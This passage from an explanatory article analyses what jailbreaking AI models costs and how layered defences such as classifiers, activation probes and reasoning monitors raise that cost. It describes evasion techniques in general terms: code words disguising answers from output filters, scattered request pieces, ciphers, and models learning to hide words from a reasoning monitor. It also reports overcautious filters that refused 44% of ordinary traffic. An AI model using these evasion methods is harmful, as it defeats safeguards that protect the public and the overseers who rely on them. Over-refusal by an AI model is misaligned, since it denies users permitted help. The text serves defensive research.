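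Screening with three requests instead of eight lowers the median cost estimate over the five domains from $164 to $122 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $285 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screening with 30 requests raises it to $323 and $979, respectively. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest under every setting tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single price.

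The choice between the average cost and the modelled attacker's cost matters just as much. For Grok 4.5 in cyber, the announcement gives $24 and the table gives $206. The lower figure is the total spending averaged over every jailbreak found. The higher figure is the modelled cost to a single attacker, including the whole search, a longer confirmation test and the correction for near-duplicates. A price quoted from this work is ambiguous unless it is labelled as one or the other.

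The $14,200 is a lower bound that follows the same reasoning as the rule of dividing by three when no attempt succeeds. If a universal jailbreak exists, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker searching this way would have to spend at least that much. But the bound is identical for all four models and both attackers. By their formula, it should vary with each model's price per try and be up to 13 times higher for the attacker who skips the screen. It is probably best treated as a common ceiling on what the test could measure. It puts Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol well above the other two, but can't rank them against each other.

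The bound also covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. This test can't show whether breaking one of those models with an adaptive attack would cost less than $14,200 or more.

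All the dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, which took people time to build. According to the announcement, the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

Developers have since released newer models. Timm and colleagues promise to update the leaderboard, but the July prices don't apply to new versions. In their tests, Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, while the expert had found ten for Grok 4.3. But random search found more in total for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

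In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers several later models and reports rates rather than prices. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures don't measure the cost of a universal jailbreak, because prompt injection is a different kind of attack and the number of tries is fixed. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a test that stops after a few tries could make them look stronger than they are.

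### Finding an attack and using it

FAR.AI's prices are for finding a universal jailbreak. Using it afterwards costs only the price of a query, perhaps repeated once or twice. The earlier formula for fixed setup tokens also works in dollars. With a search cost of $D$, a price per use of $u$, a success rate of $p$ and $n$ answers wanted, it becomes

$$\text{cost per answer} = \frac{D}{n} + \frac{u}{p}$$

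Take an attack that costs $300 to find and five cents to use, and that works 80% of the time:

| Answers wanted | Share of the search cost | Cost of use | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300.00 | $0.06 | $300.06 |
| 10 | $30.00 | $0.06 | $30.06 |
| 100 | $3.00 | $0.06 | $3.06 |
| 1,000 | $0.30 | $0.06 | $0.36 |
| 10,000 | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.09 |

An attack that has to run a new search for every request, at $5 per answer, would be cheaper for up to 60 answers and more expensive after that. A cost comparison therefore has to include the number of answers the attacker wants.

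The number of answers also depends on how long the attack lasts. If the provider blocks it after 50 answers, the search adds $6 to the cost of each one. Someone who copies a working attack from a forum pays nothing for the search. According to FAR.AI's announcement, the components of some successful jailbreaks were on public sites, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well because providers patch them, so the attacker may still have to adapt a copied prompt.

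Knowing which attacks succeeded in earlier tests also reduces the number of attempts needed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) took the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had reproduced and tried up to five per request, starting with those that had succeeded most often on an earlier set of 50 requests. On GPT-5.2, the first attack succeeded for 36% of requests, and at least one of the five succeeded for 77%. These rates imply between 3.2 and 3.8 attempts per success. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attack succeeded for 92% of requests, and the average was 1.14 attempts per request. These counts exclude the work of reproducing the 30 attacks and measuring their earlier success rates ($D$ in the formula).

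The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also scores a jailbreak's ease of discovery separately from its ease of deployment. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework rates each from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak that took months to find but anyone can paste into a chat window would score low on ease of discovery and high on ease of deployment. The framework also scores how much the attacker gains and how widely the attack applies. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then.

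### Expert time

None of these measures includes the attacker's own time, although skill can matter more than spending. In FAR.AI's tests, 77% of the expert's 500 candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's candidates were therefore about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini.

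The published prices cover only the random search, and Timm and colleagues don't report how long the expert took. If the expert's time cost $100 an hour, one hour would cost more than the $58 average for Grok 4.5. Random search may therefore be the cheaper method for one jailbreak on a weak model, even though most of its tries fail.

Labour may be the largest cost of attacking a well-defended model, and API charges don't include it. The title of Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming". At $100 an hour, even 2,000 hours would cost $200,000, about 14 times FAR.AI's lower bound, although the two figures describe different defences and different kinds of search.

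Hours are harder to compare than dollars. The total hours for a large group of testers don't show how long one tester would need, because many work in parallel and repeat each other's failures. Skill also affects the total, since a specialist may find in a day a jailbreak that a beginner would never find. A useful report would give the hours up to each success, the hours of testers who never succeeded, and the testers' experience and access. If nobody succeeds, the total supports only a lower bound on the time needed, as with tokens.

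### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which of two attacks uses less text on the same model? | Tokens per success |
| How many chances does the provider have to notice? | Queries per success, failed attempts included |
| How much work does an attack take on a downloaded model? | Computation per success |
| What would a large number of harmful answers cost? | Dollars to find the attack, shared over its uses, plus dollars per use |
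| Which hosted model is harder to break? | Dollars to find a universal jailbreak, with the same candidates and assumed attacker |
| How long could a model hold out against specialists? | Expert hours up to each success |

An attack can use few queries but a lot of computation, or the reverse. Suppose one attacker runs a search on a downloaded model for ten hours at $1 an hour, then gets an answer from the target with five queries at five cents each. Another sends the target 200 queries at the same price per query and does no computation of their own. They spend almost the same amount, $10.25 and $10. But if each query carries a 1% chance of detection, the provider has about a 5% chance of catching the first attacker and an 87% chance of catching the second.

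## How defences change the cost of an attack

Suppose someone asks the model that refuses everything about umbrellas "How do I mend a broken ____?" and adds a clue to the missing word. On a hosted service, several safeguards may check the exchange, and each reads a different part of it:

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it can find here |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt | A repair question with a gap and a clue |
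| Reasoning monitor | The model's hidden reasoning | Often the recovered word, "umbrella" |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers | Possibly a pattern linked to umbrellas |
| Output filter | The answer | Advice on splinting an umbrella's rib |

The clue hides the word "umbrella" only from the input filter. The model has to recover the word to answer the question, and the word or its meaning can then appear in the reasoning, the activations and the answer. An attacker therefore benefits most from a task that the main model can solve and the input filter can't. But an easy task also helps the later safeguards that check the reasoning, activations and answer, because the more reliably the model recovers the request, the more often they can detect it.

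### Disguising the answer as well

The attacker can also ask for a disguised answer. If the model writes "lamp" wherever it means "umbrella", an output filter that checks only the answer receives what looks like advice about lamps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier filters with such substitutions. They also scattered pieces of a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble.

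An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, so it has a better chance of identifying what a code word like "lamp" stands for. It can also catch a request split into scattered pieces, though late, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a way that looks like a cipher.

Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and running probes on its activations, neither of which depends on the form of the answer. An attacker may have less control over how the model writes its reasoning, because developers train models to follow users' style instructions in visible answers but don't need to do so for the reasoning. Activations reflect what the model is computing, not only the words it produces.

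Either check can fail. A model may fill an easy gap without writing the missing word in its reasoning. If developers train the model to get past the monitor that reads its reasoning, it may learn to leave out words that would alert the monitor. Baker and colleagues raised this risk in 2025. Probes need calibration, and a recovered request helps only if the probe has learned to recognise that kind of harm.

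Disguising both the request and the answer also makes the answers worse. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the first attack left the model little better than chance, while the second left it a good deal of its ability.

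### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the best-documented example of layered safeguards. Sharma and colleagues built the first version. They wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted categories of content in plain language, then used a model without refusal training to generate prompts and answers for each category. They translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and used them to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

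They also trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the answer. The classifier could then block the instruction to write "lamp" instead of "umbrella", even if it did not identify the topic of the conversation.

At each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful, and it stops the answer when that estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared. One apparent universal jailbreak in the tests came from a software error that sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

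To test a prototype filter, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter suitable for everyday use would work.

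Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random 10% of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place. The last column is one divided by the success rate:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 6 |
| Refusal training | 14% | 7 |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 50 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 200 |

The two classifiers together raised the number of attempts per success 28-fold, compared with less than 1.2-fold for refusal training. These figures are specific to the prompts tested, which participants had often reworded so heavily to get past the classifiers that even a model with no safeguards rarely gave a detailed answer. An attacker who faced only refusal training could ask more directly and would probably succeed more than 14% of the time, so 28-fold may understate what the classifiers add.

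### When layers multiply the cost

If an attempt costs $\bar{b}$ on average and would succeed with probability $p$ without any filters, then with $k$ filters

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\bar{b}}{p \cdot m_1 \cdot m_2 \cdots m_k}$$

Here $m_1$ is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the first filter misses, $m_2$ is the share of those that the second filter also misses, and so on. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks raise the number of tokens needed per success 100-fold if their errors are independent, but only tenfold, the same as one filter alone, if they miss the same attacks.

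The formula assigns every attempt the same cost. When an input filter blocks a prompt before the model generates anything, the attempt may cost the attacker very little. Dollars per success can then rise by less than queries per success.

### A cheaper version and its cost in refusals

Sharma and colleagues reduced refusals in an improved version of the prototype, which they trained to block information about chemical weapons. Anthropic's 2025 announcement reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, which would raise the token cost per success about 20-fold if each attempt used the same number of tokens. It refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's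 wider range of subjects, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Ciphers and encodings aimed at the output classifier were among the most successful techniques.

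Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader which answers were good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions in an answer to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

### The second generation

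Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems by how often red-teamers found a high-risk vulnerability, which they define as an attack that gets more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Running cost (first = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Queries per vulnerability | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
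| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a probe checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works well because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers, so the classifier can catch attacks that the probe misses.

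The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, it performed nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to fool a probe, and an attacker who tried to might do better. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

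Queries per vulnerability rose almost fourfold from the first system to the last, but red-teamers found only one vulnerability in the last system, which is too few to establish a trend. At the first system's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence of an improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

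The effort needed to break a defence also has to include failed work. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, nearly all of it without finding anything. The one vulnerability in that system took its finder 30 hours, while four attacks that got all the questions answered in the first system took an average of 27 hours each to find. Comparing only these discovery times would make the newer defence seem to have added very little.

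The reduction in running cost is much clearer. Anthropic says the extra computation is about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the original version. On a $1 million computing bill, this would add about $10,000 instead of $237,000.

Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table above, however, the input and output classifiers refused only 0.073% of queries. The last system refused about a third fewer than that, but more than either of the two systems in between. The 0.05% includes any real attacks that were refused, so the share of harmless queries refused must be somewhat lower.

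### Why two developers' models held

Timm and colleagues attribute the resistance of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers only had outside access to the models and couldn't switch off one layer at a time to test it.

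Their own data allow a partial check. They recorded how often each service blocked a plain harmful request before the model generated anything. The table averages their two sets of requests:

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
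| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

In biology, all four services blocked most requests at this stage, and random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. But in chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no requests this way and still resisted the attack, while Grok 4.5 blocked 39% and had universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance in chemistry must come mostly from its refusal training or from later checks.

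Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor reasoning and activations, give input and output filters the whole conversation, and make sure those filters can read common encodings, structured data and text inside images. They also recommend training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a prompt can't switch off safety behaviour. Finally, they advise testing jailbreaks in combination as well as singly, which matters here because attackers can easily combine auxiliary tasks with role-play or an encoding.

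### Measuring the effect of one defence

A defence can raise the cost per success by making attacks fail more often, by making each attempt longer, or both. Miah and colleagues measure the combined effect with a ratio they call the Defense Robustness Index:

$$\text{DRI} = \frac{\text{cost per success with the defence}}{\text{cost per success without it}} = \frac{\bar{b}_{\text{def}}}{\bar{b}_{\text{base}}} \times \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{base}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{def}}}$$

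The TRACE defence trains a model to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation, and scores a harmless and a harmful reading of what the user wants. It then answers fully, answers with caution or declines.

Across seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. If effort per attempt had stayed the same, this alone would have raised the cost per success about 5.2 times. The DRI for each attack includes the change in effort, which the third column recovers by dividing the DRI by the ratio of success rates:

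| Attack | Effect of fewer successes | Effect of longer attempts (implied) | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Crescendo | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| X-Teaming | 4.4 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| FITD | 4.0 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 4.5 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| ActorAttack | 10.7 | 1.1 | 11.9 |
| ICON | 51.0 | 2.4 | 121.9 |

Chain-of-Attacks attempts became two and a half times as long, so the change in success rate alone explains less than half of the increase in tokens per success.

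ICON's DRI of 121.9 is very uncertain because it is based on two successes in 120 requests. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate gives a DRI from about 35 to 450. The median of the seven values, 6.5, is a better summary than the mean of 24, because ICON accounts for most of the mean.

An attacker who can choose between attacks will also switch to whichever needs the fewest tokens per success under the defence. Suppose one attack needs 1,000 tokens per success and another needs 2,000, and a defence multiplies the first figure by 100 and the second by three. The attacker switches to the second attack and uses 6,000 tokens per success, six times as many as before the defence. Miah and colleagues use different units for different attacks, so their figures can't show which one would need the fewest tokens against TRACE.

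TRACE, a defence against multi-turn attacks, illustrates how to measure a change in the cost of an attack. Miah and colleagues also tested it against one single-turn attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for persuasive strategies with up to ten attempts per request. TRACE cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 90.8% to 38.3% and raised its average number of attempts from 3.5 to 8.0, for a DRI of about 5.4. None of these tests isolated auxiliary tasks, so the results are not evidence about them.

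### Whom a higher cost stops

Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of each independent try from 40% to 2%, which raises the average number of tokens needed per success 20-fold. The chance that someone who gives up after five tries gets an answer falls from 92% to 10%. Someone prepared to make 200 tries still succeeds 98% of the time, unless the provider closes the account first. The defence therefore stops most casual users but barely lowers the chance of success for a patient attacker with money and spare accounts.

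The evidence on Anthropic's filters is consistent with this. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the system with two text classifiers in sequence to answer every question as fully as an unguarded model. Outside the programme, expert red-teamers using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for it, though with substantial effort. Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude that a well-resourced attacker can evade deployed classifiers and keep nearly all of a model's ability.

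Defences may be more effective against long projects than against single questions. Sharma and colleagues model a scientific process as a series of steps. They assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant in their tests, which gives a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a ten-step project. But they also assume that the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker could fill some of the gaps from textbooks or another model.

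Any one developer can achieve only a limited amount because attackers can, as Timm and colleagues put it, "shop around" for another model. What matters is the cost of breaking the cheapest model that can do the job. Doubling the cost of breaking the two strongest models would make no difference to an attacker who could use the one that cost $58 to break.

Jailbreaks are harder to prevent in open-weight models. Some of these models resist many attacks, as GPT-OSS-120B did, but a developer can't monitor a downloaded copy or update its safeguards. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to draft harmful requests for their tests and to write the answers they used to build their grading checklists.

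A strong defence on the best model still has value if the alternatives are worse at the task, because the attacker must then accept less capable help or spend more tokens jailbreaking the best model. That value shrinks as weaker and open models catch up, which is one argument for a minimum standard that all frontier developers meet, as Timm and colleagues propose.

### The burden on ordinary users

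A model that refuses everything has an infinite cost per successful jailbreak and no use. Miah and colleagues came some way towards this in one experiment, when they simplified TRACE's training reward and left out examples of sensitive but harmless conversations:

| Version | X-Teaming success | Chain-of-Attacks success | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.8% | 98.3% | 6.8% |
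| TRACE | 20.8% | 21.7% | 7.0% |
| TRACE with simplified training | 0.8% | 3.3% | 36.7% |

X-Teaming succeeds about 26 times less often against the simplified version than against the full version, but the simplified version also refuses more than a third of a set of harmless prompts that sound sensitive. The full version refuses only slightly more of these prompts than the undefended model does. Reports of a cost ratio should therefore include a refusal rate measured on the same version of the model.

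Even a low refusal rate produces many refusals on a large service. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. If 20 of those million queries were attacks and the filter caught 19, the other 481 refusals would be mistakes. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic would have refused 440,000 queries per million.

Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic. An average over all users can therefore look negligible while chemists regularly get refusals. Developers could report false refusals separately for the fields closest to each restricted subject, using real questions from people in those fields.

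Defences that reason also use tokens on every message. TRACE generates an average of 251 reasoning tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack. Harmless conversations still account for most of the total, because ordinary users send far more messages than attackers.
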